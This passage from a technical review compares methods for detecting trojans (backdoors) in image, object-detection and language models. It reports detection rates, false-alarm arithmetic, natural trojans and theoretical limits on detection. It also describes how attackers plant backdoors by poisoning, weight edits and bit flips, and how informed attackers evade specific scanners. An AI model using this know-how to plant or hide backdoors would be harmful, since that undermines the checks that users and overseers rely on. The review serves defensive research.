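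MIST then measures the same distances between the trusted version and the new one. It combines them into a single number, the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each class normally changes and which classes tend to change together. In theory, one harmless update in 1,000 should exceed the threshold, which is about 29.6 for ten classes. With 15 examples and up to 43 classes, the estimate of normal variation is rough, so MIST applies a standard statistical correction to stabilize it.

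On four datasets and eight attacks, MIST classified 95% of updates correctly and flagged none of 40 clean ones. Neural Cleanse and ABS were 64% and 73% accurate, but they had no earlier version to compare with. When Pasini and colleagues added another clean update before the suspicious one, more ordinary changes built up since the trusted version. MIST's accuracy fell to 89%, and it flagged six of 40 clean models. All the models were ResNet-18s, so the results provide little evidence about larger networks.

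### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI teams examined more than the final layer and worked on many kinds of model. A typical detector was a classifier trained on models labelled as clean or trojaned. Its inputs were statistics from all the layers, such as averages, extremes and measures of matrix structure. Reese and colleagues report the following results for one team, including the total time to scan all the models in each round.

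| Task | AUC | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | 9–12 minutes each |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 | 10 and 17 minutes |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |

In another experiment, detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. In a large network, a trojan can be spread over many small changes, each hard to tell from normal variation. A large network also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which ones matter. Reese and colleagues warn that differences between architectures may explain part of the trend. Size is also not the only factor, since the same team's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.72 between rounds of malware detection.

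A simpler detector selected up to 1,000 informative weights and fitted a logistic regression directly to them. The regression multiplies each weight by its own multiplier and estimates the probability of a trojan from the sum. Its AUC was 0.96 in one object-detection round and 0.52 in another, where the best competing method reached 0.93.

This approach depends on comparing the same weight across models, which is difficult for networks trained from scratch. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so equivalent weights can be in different positions. Sorting the weights in each layer by size partly solves the problem. On models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. K-arm optimisation had found no trojans in models from this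 competition, but the weight detector had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the competition.

Sorting made results worse when the models all started from the same pretrained network. Their neurons were already in matching positions, and sorting discarded that information. For one group of ResNet models, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

Even when weight analysis is correct, it gives only a probability that the model is trojaned, not a trigger that an investigator could test. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models quickly with weight analysis and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

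The high average weight that Fields and colleagues found in image models does not always appear in other kinds of network. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for it in models that judge whether a program has a security flaw or whether two programs do the same thing. The trojaned models gave the attacker's answer when the code contained a harmless extra statement or a renamed variable. In plots of the final layer's weights, the target class looked no different from the other class, even when the researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classification layer, where they had expected the trojan to be most visible. They suggest that the models were too large for the change in weights to show, or the triggers were too subtle to require much change.

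## Which attacks do the detectors catch, and which do they miss?

Several detectors reliably catch universal trojans with patch triggers. Label-specific trojans are much harder to find, and most detectors miss trojans that have no fixed trigger pattern. These differences are hard to quantify because the same detector can find 97% of trojans in one study and 35% in another. Detection rates are comparable only for detectors run on the same models. Two large studies made such comparisons, but in both, the testers had built one of the detectors.

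### FreeEagle and its rivals on four datasets

Fu and colleagues compared FreeEagle with five other detectors in 2023. They trained thousands of models on four datasets, mostly using one network for each: GoogLeNet for 43 kinds of traffic sign, ResNet-50 for 20 ImageNet classes, VGG-16 for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and a seven-layer network for handwritten digits. They put the trigger on images equal to 20% of the dataset for universal trojans, and on half of the victim class's images for label-specific ones.

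Each combination of dataset, trigger and kind of trojan had its own threshold, chosen to allow at most 5% false positives on the models used to set it. The results are averages over ten random splits of the models. The detectors all had false positive rates of about 5% or less, so their true positive rates can be compared directly.

FreeEagle found 97–99% of universal patch trojans, depending on the dataset. Neural Cleanse found 75–100%, ABS 37–71%, and Wang and colleagues' data-free detector, DF-TND, 0–76%. FreeEagle found 71–89% of label-specific patch trojans, while Neural Cleanse found 0–23%, ABS 35–56% and DF-TND 0–19%.

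Label-specific trojans reduce the detection rates of Neural Cleanse and DF-TND the most, because these detectors look for a change that works on inputs of every class. Fu and colleagues report that every detector did worse on label-specific trojans than on universal ones, but their results include exceptions. On CIFAR-10, for instance, ABS found 37% of the universal patch trojans and 56% of the label-specific ones.

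Blended triggers were harder for FreeEagle to detect than patches. It found between 73% and 99% of universal trojans with blended triggers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a patch affects only a few neurons, so each of those neurons needs a strong link to the target label. A blend covers the whole image and can spread its effect over many weaker links.

Neural Cleanse did almost as well on universal blended triggers (68–100%) as on patches, which is surprising for a method that relies on trigger size. The attackers blended at a strength of 0.2, so on a 32 × 32-pixel picture the trigger's mask adds up to 0.2 × 1,024 = 205, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 patch. Neural Cleanse probably found smaller patterns that set off the same trojans.

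It did much worse on filter triggers, which its mask and pattern cannot reproduce. It found 13–51% of the universal trojans that used them, while FreeEagle found 79–100%. DF-TND found 90% in the ResNet-50 models and none in the CIFAR-10 or digit models.

The detectors differed most on natural-feature and composite triggers. The natural-feature trigger was a green meadow in the background. FreeEagle found 62% of these trojans and ABS found 31%, while Neural Cleanse and DF-TND found none. FreeEagle also found 86% of the composite trojans, compared with 16% for ABS and none for the other two. ANP did best on composite triggers, finding 90%, but it found only 10% of the natural-feature trojans. Fu and colleagues adapted ANP for detection from a method for removing trojans. It disturbs a model's neurons and checks whether accuracy drops unusually far, which requires labelled clean images.

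### A larger benchmark with newer detectors

In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner and seven other detectors on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models. The models covered 12 architectures and four datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. All the trojans were universal, but they came from ten attacks, including patches, blends, slight warping, changes to an image's frequencies and input-specific triggers. The attackers poisoned 10% of the training data.

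False positive rates varied widely in this study, so the next table also shows the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points. This difference is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect detector. (The differences come from unrounded rates.)

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | 97% | 1% | 96 |
| Average final-layer weight (Fields and colleagues) | 64% | 11% | 53 |
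| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 14% | 45 |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| FreeEagle | 38% | 12% | 26 |
| MM-BD | 39% | 21% | 17 |
| DF-TND | 22% | 10% | 12 |

BARBIE, which makes artificial representations of two classes compete, has the second-highest true positive rate but flagged more than half of the clean models. On a site with 100 trojaned models among 10,000, it would flag 88 trojaned models and about 5,800 clean ones. DFBScanner would flag 97 trojaned models and about 90 clean ones. The average-weight test, one of the simplest methods here, had a larger difference between its true and false positive rates than every other detector except DFBScanner.

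Two rows in the table need an explanation. Yu and colleagues report a total of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but their results for the four datasets (20, 95, 390 and 195 detections) add up to 700 out of 1,200, or 58%. BARBIE's reported rate, 87.85%, does not correspond to a whole number of models out of 1,200. The same figure appears in Yu, Yin and colleagues' paper on HTell, where it matches 1,186 of 1,350 trojaned models, so BARBIE's row probably describes that slightly larger collection.

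Neural Cleanse also used the training set, which few users would have, so this was not a data-limited test. To save time on traffic signs and TinyImageNet, the testers had Neural Cleanse and DF-TND search only for the presumed target label. They say this had a negligible effect on accuracy, but a real user would not know which label to choose.

The digit models are the only part of the benchmark where every trojan had a patch trigger. Neural Cleanse found all 20 trojans there and flagged none of the 22 clean models. FreeEagle found seven of the trojans, and DF-TND found eight but also flagged 11 clean models. Neural Cleanse missed many trojans on the other datasets, where most of the attacks used other kinds of trigger.

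DFBScanner also did worse on two kinds of CIFAR-10 model. It found 80% of the trojans in VGG-16 models and 66% in a small network with six convolutional layers, compared with at least 96% in every other combination of architecture and dataset in the full collection of 4,320 trojaned models. Both networks end in several fully connected layers, and Yu and colleagues think that the trojan's trace spreads across these layers, while DFBScanner reads only the last one. On traffic signs, the detection rates for the same two networks were 97% and 99%, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of classes.

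DFBScanner did even worse on the small network when Yu and colleagues varied the size, colour and position of the patch. It found only eight of 32 such trojans in the versions of this network trained on CIFAR-10, while MM-BD found 14. In four other architectures trained on CIFAR-10, DFBScanner found 127 of 128.

### Edited weights, multiple targets and poisoned encoders

An attacker can also plant a trojan by editing a finished model's weights. Yu and colleagues tested an attack that does this in about 11 milliseconds without any data. DFBScanner found all 64 trojans and flagged no clean models. MM-BD, which looks for a class whose logit can exceed the others by an unusually large margin, found two of the 64. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that BARBIE also found all 64 but flagged 29 of 64 clean models.

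The average-weight test's detection rate can depend heavily on the model's architecture. It found all 32 trojans in ResNet-18 models but only one of 32 in VGG-16 models.

Bit-flip attacks change individual bits of a model's stored weights, possibly while the model is running. DFBScanner found all 40 trojans inserted this way with no false alarms, and MM-BD found 17. However, DFBScanner reads the final layer, which most bit-flip attacks change because this takes the fewest flips. Its result is therefore weak evidence that it would catch edits made deeper in the network.

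In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target label. The trigger might turn class 1 into class 2, class 2 into class 3 and so on, with the last class becoming the first. DFBScanner, which compares whole profiles instead of looking for one unusual class, flagged all 120 all-to-all models.

HTell feeds random features into a network's last layers and usually checks for one dominant class. All-to-all trojans don't produce one, so Yu, Yin and colleagues adapted HTell to compare whole profiles as well. The adapted version found 693 of 700 all-to-all trojans and wrongly flagged 4% of clean models. BARBIE found 592 of the trojans but wrongly flagged 57% of clean models.

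The same version of HTell found 86 of 88 models with clean-label trojans and flagged three of 30 clean models. BARBIE found 85 and flagged nine of the clean models.

Another attack poisons an encoder, a network that someone else will use as the first part of their own classifier. The victim trains the final layers on clean pictures, but the finished classifier inherits the trojan. Weight statistics could easily miss this, since the attacker never touches the final layers. Of 120 such trojans, the average-weight test found only three, MM-BD seven, BARBIE 108 and HTell 119. HTell's success suggests that the poisoned features still affect how the victim's new layers respond, even though the average weights look normal.

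### Trojans without a trigger pattern

Berta and colleagues planted semantic trojans by adding unrelated natural images to one of a model's existing classes. The added images came from a group of related CIFAR-100 classes for CIFAR-10 models, and from another ImageNet class for models trained on Imagenette, which contains ten ImageNet classes. They trained three collections of models per dataset, each with 14 clean and 14 trojaned models. For each dataset, one collection was trained normally and the other two were trained adversarially at different strengths.

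Each detector's score is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. K-arm optimisation's best score was 0.36, on CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training, where it flagged five more of the 14 trojaned models than of the 14 clean ones. It scored 0 on four of the other five collections and −0.07 on the last, where it flagged one more clean model than trojaned models.

DF-TND labelled every CIFAR-10 model as clean. Its highest score was 14.22, far below its threshold of 100. A lower threshold might have separated some of the trojaned models from the clean ones, but the researchers used the recommended settings and reported no AUC for the scores.

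The researchers' own method did much better, scoring between 0.86 and 1 in all six collections when it compared models using ordinary test images. It measures how far a model's outputs are from those of clean reference models. But it requires the original training set and the exact training recipe, so someone who has downloaded a stranger's model could not use it. The researchers imagine it being used by a consumer-protection authority that orders a model from a commercial training service, specifies the data, and checks the model it receives.

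They did not test FreeEagle, which detected 62% of natural-feature trojans. That result suggests that some semantic trojans might also be detectable without images. However, a natural-feature trojan uses something like a meadow to change the label of a sheep, which the model already knows, while a semantic trojan adds a new kind of picture to a class.

### Results by type of attack

The next table collects these results. Figures are comparable only within a row, where they come from the same study or closely matched collections. The all-to-all row is an exception, because its two detectors were tested on different sets of models. The 2023 rows give the range of true positive rates across datasets, with false positive rates of about 5% or less. The 2026 rows give the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate. A dash means the study did not test the detector on that attack.

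K-arm optimisation was not part of either large comparison. Its results come from small tests by Shen and colleagues, except for the semantic row.

| Attack | Study | Neural Cleanse | DF-TND | FreeEagle | MM-BD | BARBIE | DFBScanner | K-arm (separate tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, patch | 2023 | 75–100% | 0–76% | 97–99% | – | – | – | 7 of 7 |
| Universal, blended | 2023 | 68–100% | 0–32% | 73–99% | – | – | – | – |
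| Universal, filter | 2023 | 13–51% | 0–90% | 79–100% | – | – | – | Out of scope |
| Label-specific, patch | 2023 | 0–23% | 0–19% | 71–89% | – | – | – | 6 of 6 (clean-label) |
| Label-specific, blended | 2023 | 0–33% | 1–23% | 70–76% | – | – | – | – |
| Label-specific, filter | 2023 | 0–28% | 3–38% | 72–84% | – | – | – | Out of scope |
| Natural feature | 2023 | 0% | 0% | 62% | – | – | – | – |
| Composite | 2023 | 0% | 0% | 86% | – | – | – | Out of scope |
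| Universal, patch (digits) | 2026 | 100%, 0% | 40%, 50% | 35%, 14% | 60%, 23% | 95%, 15% | 100%, 0% | – |
| Universal, ten attacks | 2026 | 58%, 14% | 22%, 10% | 38%, 12% | 39%, 21% | 88%, 59% | 97%, 1% | – |
| Fast weight edit | 2026 | – | – | – | 3%, 19% | 100%, 45% | 100%, 0% | – |
| Bit flips | 2026 | – | – | – | 43%, 10% | 100%, 15% | 100%, 0% | – |
| All-to-all | 2026 | – | – | – | – | 85%, 57% | 100%, not given | – |
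| Clean-label | 2026 | – | – | – | – | 97%, 30% | – | – |
| Poisoned encoder | 2026 | – | – | – | 6%, 12% | 90%, 10% | – | – |
| Input-specific | K-arm's own | – | – | – | – | – | – | 8 of 8 |
| Semantic (CIFAR-10) | Berta and colleagues | – | 0%, 0% | – | – | – | – | Difference of 36 points at best |

The most important gap is in DFBScanner's column, because Yu and colleagues report no results for trojans with a single victim class, or for natural-feature or composite triggers. A label-specific trojan should leave a weaker trace in the final layer than a universal one, so DFBScanner's 97% may not hold for label-specific trojans. Each of K-arm's perfect scores comes from only six to eight trojaned models. In Zhao and colleagues' much larger test, K-arm detected none of the 500 trojaned models from the Trojan Detection Challenge.

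### Object detectors

An image classifier gives a picture one label, while an object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. An attacker therefore has more options against an object detector. A trigger can make the detector miss every object in the scene, mislabel them all, or report many objects that are not there.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 216 object detectors with such scene-level trojans and 72 clean ones, using two architectures (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) and two datasets. ODSCAN, a scanner that adapts trigger inversion to object detection, labelled every model as clean.

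ODSCAN saves time by assuming that the trigger affects a small area and turns one particular class into another. Scene-level trojans break both assumptions. ODSCAN also looks for patches of a single colour, but a real trigger could be a chessboard pattern. Increasing the search from 30 steps to 100 did not help.

A second scanner, MIA, works only on object detectors that propose regions and then classify them, such as Faster R-CNN. It looks for disagreement between the two stages. MIA found 56–78% of the trojans that hide objects, with no false alarms, but none of those that add objects. Its AUC for the added-object trojans was 0, so every trojaned model scored below every clean one. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have separated the two groups perfectly, but a user who didn't know the attack would have no reason to do that.

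Wang, Zhao and colleagues built a third scanner, DistScan, which does not search for a trigger. An object detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes and then removes the duplicates. DistScan computes each class's share of the candidates on clean images and compares it with that class's share of the training data. The two should roughly match in a clean model, but trojan training tends to shift the candidate shares even when no trigger is present.

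If P is the list of training shares, Q is the list of candidate shares and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q is

JS = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two lists are identical. Suppose three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training objects. Candidate shares of 52%, 29% and 19% give a divergence of about 0.0002, while shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give 0.022. DistScan flags the model if the divergence is above a threshold.

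DistScan found 204 of the 216 trojans and averaged 97% accuracy. Each method used the threshold that maximised its accuracy on the tested models, so a user should expect somewhat lower accuracy. DistScan's AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was between 0.91 and 1. Its AUC averaged 0.87 on 360 further models with other attacks and architectures, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN.

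DistScan is a data-limited method that needs the class counts of the training set and some clean images, such as ten cropped objects per class for Faster R-CNN. The best kind of image depends on the model. On one dataset, replacing the crops with whole scenes reduced DistScan's accuracy on Faster R-CNN models from 96% to 68%, but it worked best on YOLOv5 models when given whole scenes.

### Why published rates disagree

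A detector's results often get much worse when other people test it. The next table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate for three detectors.

| Detector | Models | Developers' result | Result in the 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle | Digit classifiers with universal patch trojans | 97%, 3% | 35%, 14% |
| MM-BD | CIFAR-10 classifiers | 91%, 11% | 33%, 29% |
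| BARBIE | Classifiers from four datasets | 84–100%, at most 4% | 88%, 59% |

The network's architecture explains some of these differences. The FreeEagle paper used a seven-layer network for digits, while the 2026 benchmark used two smaller ones, which have fewer suitable layers at which to cut the network. DF-TND, whose original AUC was 0.99, found 76% of universal patch trojans in ResNet-50 models but 23% in GoogLeNet models and none in VGG-16 models. Fu and colleagues suggest that DF-TND can reconstruct better input images from deeper networks.

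Larger networks can be harder to scan. Yu, Yin and colleagues tested BARBIE on ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and it found 44, 22 and 13 of 48 trojans, respectively. They used the same number of search steps for each size, so the larger networks may have needed more steps.

Having more classes helps detectors that look for an unusual class, but it does not guarantee success. FreeEagle found 99% of universal blended trojans in models with 43 classes and 73% in models with ten, though the architectures also differed. In the 2026 benchmark, it found only 24% of the trojans in 200-class models.

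Training choices affect clean models as well as trojaned ones. Yu and colleagues trained their clean models from different random starting points, and they think this variety caused many of BARBIE's false alarms. Fu and colleagues trained all their models with data augmentation (altered copies of the training images, such as flipped or shifted ones). They say FreeEagle is less reliable without it, especially for label-specific trojans. For universal trojans, they also poisoned twice the share of the data that the attackers in the 2026 benchmark did.

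How a study sets thresholds can change the results even on the same models. In the 2023 study, FreeEagle's true positive rate averaged 83% across the 26 combinations of dataset, trigger and kind of trojan when each combination had its own threshold. With one threshold for all the models, it was 65%. Neural Cleanse's rate fell from 36% to 28%. The single threshold is closer to real use, because a user does not know which attack to prepare for. Some of the gap could also come from unequal numbers of models in each combination, which a simple average ignores.

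Reference models can give one detector an advantage over another. Yu and colleagues used the same reference collection to set up every detector, and readjusted the thresholds of several other detectors to make the comparison with DFBScanner fairer. But DFBScanner still gained more from the collection, because it also used those models to choose indicators and build its clean profile.

Studies also differ in what they count as a detection. BARBIE does not name a target label, so any trojaned model it flags counts as a detection. Yu, Yin and colleagues warn that its true positive rate is therefore not directly comparable with those of detectors that must also identify the label.

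Running someone else's detector is difficult, and small differences in its settings can matter. The two 2026 papers share several researchers, and each tested DF-TND on 280 trojaned TinyImageNet models with the same four architectures. One reports a detection rate of 27% and the other 0.7%, both with a false positive rate of 2.3%. Developers know how to get good results from their own method but may not know how to get them from a rival's. FreeEagle had the best overall result in its developers' study but found 38% of trojans in the next group's. DFBScanner's 97% and HTell's 99% also come from their developers, so other testers may well get lower figures.

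## Can a scan show that a model is free of trojans?

A model that passes a scan may still have a trojan. How much reassurance a pass gives depends on how common trojans are and on whether the attacker's trojan resembles the ones used to test the scanner.

### How often a flag is right

Yu and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95% for DFBScanner, the best result in their benchmark. If a platform hosted 100,000 models and 100 of them had trojans, DFBScanner would find about 97 of those. It would also flag 949 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 97 of the 1,046 flags, or about one in eleven, would be correct.

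A pass is much more reliable. About three of the 98,954 models that passed would have a trojan, or one in 35,000, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But the risk is this low mainly because trojans were already rare. If a user had reason to think that a model had a 50% chance of having a trojan, the chance after a pass would still be one in 36.

The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate, which is hard to measure. The 0.95% figure comes from two false alarms among 210 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.4%. On the full benchmark, DFBScanner flagged 16 of 382 clean models, or 4.19%, while its true positive rate hardly changed. At that rate, the platform would get about 4,186 false alarms, and one in 44 flagged models would have a trojan.

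For half of the flagged models to contain trojans, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show that a scanner's rate is that low, testers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Many papers give no false positive rate. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness in almost all the defences it reviewed.

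### Scanning the flagged models again

The platform can run a slower scanner on only the flagged models. DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model, so it could check all 100,000 in under two minutes, excluding loading time. K-arm optimisation averaged 278 seconds per model in TrojAI's later rounds. At that speed, one graphics processor would need 322 days to scan the whole platform, but 3.4 days to scan the 1,046 flagged models.

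Suppose a second scanner catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. The benefit of adding it depends on whether the two scanners make the same mistakes.

| Scan | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner alone | 97 | 949 | 9% |
| Second scan, unrelated mistakes | 87 | 95 | 48% |
| Second scan that repeats half the false alarms | 87 | 475 | 16% |

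Different scanners sometimes wrongly flag the same clean models. Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the TrojAI teams' best detectors flagged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean test models. Chance explains part of this overlap. If four detectors each flagged 10% of clean models at random, two or more would agree on about 5% of them. But the wrongly flagged models also had things in common. In round five, half of them came from one of the 11 training datasets. In rounds four and five, they had received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, which is surprising because adversarial training should make natural trojans rarer.

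Combining different detectors still helps. For TrojAI's third round, Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams, and it reached a cross-entropy of 0.148. Cross-entropy was higher by 0.08 to 0.23 on average for classifiers that used only one team's detectors.

A second scan of the flagged models cannot find the three trojans that the first scan missed, and in this example it misses ten more.

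### Natural trojans

Some false alarms point to a real weakness. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Schoolyards often have a soccer field nearby and military bases rarely do, so the network may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field, which would work like a trigger even though nobody planted this behaviour in the network.

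A scanner that flags this network is wrong if the user is checking for tampering, but right if the user wants to know whether an outsider can control the network's answers. Published false positive rates include such flags, because testers count a model as clean if they planted nothing in it.

Natural trojans may be very common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 of them in 56 normally trained models from the internet, more than five per model on average. The study used 20 types of planted trojan as a guide and found natural counterparts for most. Existing scanners detected at most 65 of the 315. A scanner that detected more of them could therefore have a higher false positive rate.

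Small natural triggers seem weaker than planted ones. Reese and colleagues searched for patches that would change the labels of traffic signs in models from TrojAI's round 11. The planted triggers worked almost every time, while patches of similar size, covering 5–15% of the sign, were less reliable on clean models. Patches covering 50–75% of the sign often worked on both clean and trojaned models, so a high success rate is poor evidence of an attack when the trigger is large.

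Reese and colleagues conclude from this experiment that natural trojans did not distort the programme's scores, but elsewhere in the report they say that natural trojans often led to false positives. The experiment does not settle which is right, because it measured how well the patches worked but not whether detectors tended to flag the models with the most effective patches.

They also propose a score for natural trojans that could make this comparison possible. It uses pictures of a single class and compares the network's error rate p when some feature is present with its error rate p′ when the feature is absent:

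z = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here n and n′ are the numbers of pictures in the two groups, and p\* is the error rate for both groups together. Suppose the network misclassifies 60 of 200 bases with a soccer field and 80 of 800 without one. The error rates are 30% and 10%, and p\* is 14%, so z is 0.2 / 0.027 = 7.3, far more than chance would normally produce.

Reese and colleagues tried this on a network that classified satellite images. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times with an absolute z-score of 14.3. They chose this time window from many because it had the largest score, which exaggerates the result somewhat. The time of day may also be linked to where the pictures came from. Computing the score also requires labelled images.

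Their chapter on natural trojans in language models adds little evidence, because its experiments examine only planted triggers.

Researchers disagree about whether a scanner should report natural trojans. Shen and colleagues say that a model "should not be blamed" for natural features, because the errors they cause are inevitable, and k-arm's symmetry test is meant to filter them out. Tao and colleagues reply that natural trojans are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. Their argument is stronger for a user who has to rely on the model's answers. Ideally, a scanner would report both kinds but label them separately, because they call for different responses. A planted trojan is a reason to distrust everything from the same supplier, while a natural one calls for more varied training data. Switching suppliers may not remove a natural trojan if the new model learned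 from the same pictures.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

Most published detection rates were measured on trojans that almost always work. TrojAI's testers left less reliable trojans out of the official tests, but an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with a trojan that works only some of the time.

Reese and colleagues later ran the teams' detectors on some of these rejected models. One group of models answered questions about a passage of text. The testers scored each trojan from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answers matched those the attacker wanted. Official test models needed a score above 0.75, while most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the weak trojans as on the official ones, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

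The second group consisted of larger language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors had ranked the official models perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This group had only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results show that a perfect score on strong trojans may not carry over to weaker ones.

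### Attackers who know the scanner

Detection falls further when the attacker designs the trojan to evade a particular scanner. Shen and colleagues tested this against k-arm's pre-screening on ten CIFAR-10 models, and Yu and colleagues tested two evasion strategies against DFBScanner on larger sets. The table compares the results with each scanner's usual detection rate on the same kind of model.

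| Scanner and attack | Models | Usual detection rate | Rate against informed attacker | Loss of accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-arm, moderate evasion | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 70% | 8.6 points |
| K-arm, stronger evasion | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 40% | 14.5 points |
| DFBScanner, first strategy | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 65% | 1.4 points |
| DFBScanner, first strategy | Traffic signs | 98% | 57% | 1.2 points |
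| DFBScanner, second strategy | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 12% | 2.7 points |
| DFBScanner, second strategy | Traffic signs | 98% | 2.5% | 2.3 points |

The stronger evasion of k-arm optimisation lowered accuracy so much that a customer might reject the model without scanning it. Evading DFBScanner lowered accuracy by less than three points, which a customer with no clean version for comparison would be unlikely to notice. The attack success rate fell by two to nine points.

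At a detection rate of 2.5%, passing the scan is almost no evidence that a model is free of trojans. If the chance of a trojan was 50% before the scan, it would still be 49% after a pass.

Both groups tested their own scanners against only a few strategies, so a determined attacker might do better. Shen and colleagues left attacks on the rest of k-arm optimisation to future work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of DFBScanner could easily evade it.

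### What theory says about detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer of certain kinds of model can plant trojans that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model.

Pichler and colleagues found a different limit by treating detection as a statistical test. In their setting, the attacker may replace a share of the training examples with examples from another distribution, and a standard algorithm then trains the model. The detector must decide whether the attacker replaced any examples. It must be "universal", meaning that its error rate stays below some bound α for every distribution of clean data and every attacker's distribution that differs enough from the clean one.

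They proved that a universal detector needs a training set of at least N examples, where

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

|X| is the number of different examples that could exist, and β sets how much the clean and altered distributions may overlap. If |X| is infinite, no universal detector can beat guessing.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of a million inputs, and the attacker replaces them all with random draws from a secret list of 1,000. To someone who does not know the list, each altered example looks like a clean one. Only repeated inputs reveal the attack, and with a list of 1,000 they become likely after a few dozen draws. For an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a minimum of 40 examples.

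For images, |X| is so large that repeats would practically never occur. Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector for CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, but its training set has only 50,000. This limit applies even to a detector that has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. A scanner that has only the finished model cannot do better, no matter how many clean images it gets.

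Detection is possible when the set of possible inputs is very small. With ten possible inputs, a tenth of the data altered and almost no overlap, about 27,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 10%, according to another of the paper's formulas.

These assumptions are demanding. The count for CIFAR-10 includes every possible grid of pixels, most of which look like static, and the detector must work for any distribution over them. The definition also does not require the altered data to produce a working trojan. In a small example from Pichler and colleagues, however, an attacker who knew the detector's test altered about half of 150 training examples and changed the classifier's decisions without the test detecting it.

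Pichler and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out detection in specific scenarios. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. The scanners described here all do this. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes a small trigger, and DFBScanner assumes a trace in the final layer. The theorem is therefore consistent with their good results, but it limits what a pass can mean. A pass from Neural Cleanse is evidence against trojans with small triggers, but much weaker evidence against others.

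The cryptographic proof for detectors with full access covers only two simple kinds of model, not the deep networks in the scanner tests. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers trojans that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure must learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

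Kaneko tested this on four language models using two trigger rules, both based on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With the harder rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This is little help to someone scanning an unfamiliar model, who has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a trojan. The result is more useful after an attack, when investigators may have collected enough triggered inputs to work out the rest of the rule.

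Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for protections that do not depend on detection. For example, a company that trains a model could supply a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure, including how it chose random numbers. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training. The proof would also be useful only if the customer had specified the procedure, so it would not help someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

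## Do these methods work on language models?

Scanners built for image models need major changes before they work on language models. The most successful new scanners start from the attacker's planned output, or from training text that the model has memorised, instead of searching for the trigger directly. They find most trojans that produce one fixed reply. There is much less evidence about trojans with variable outputs, or about triggers that aren't a fixed phrase.

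### What breaks when the input is text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Google's Gemma has 256,000. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

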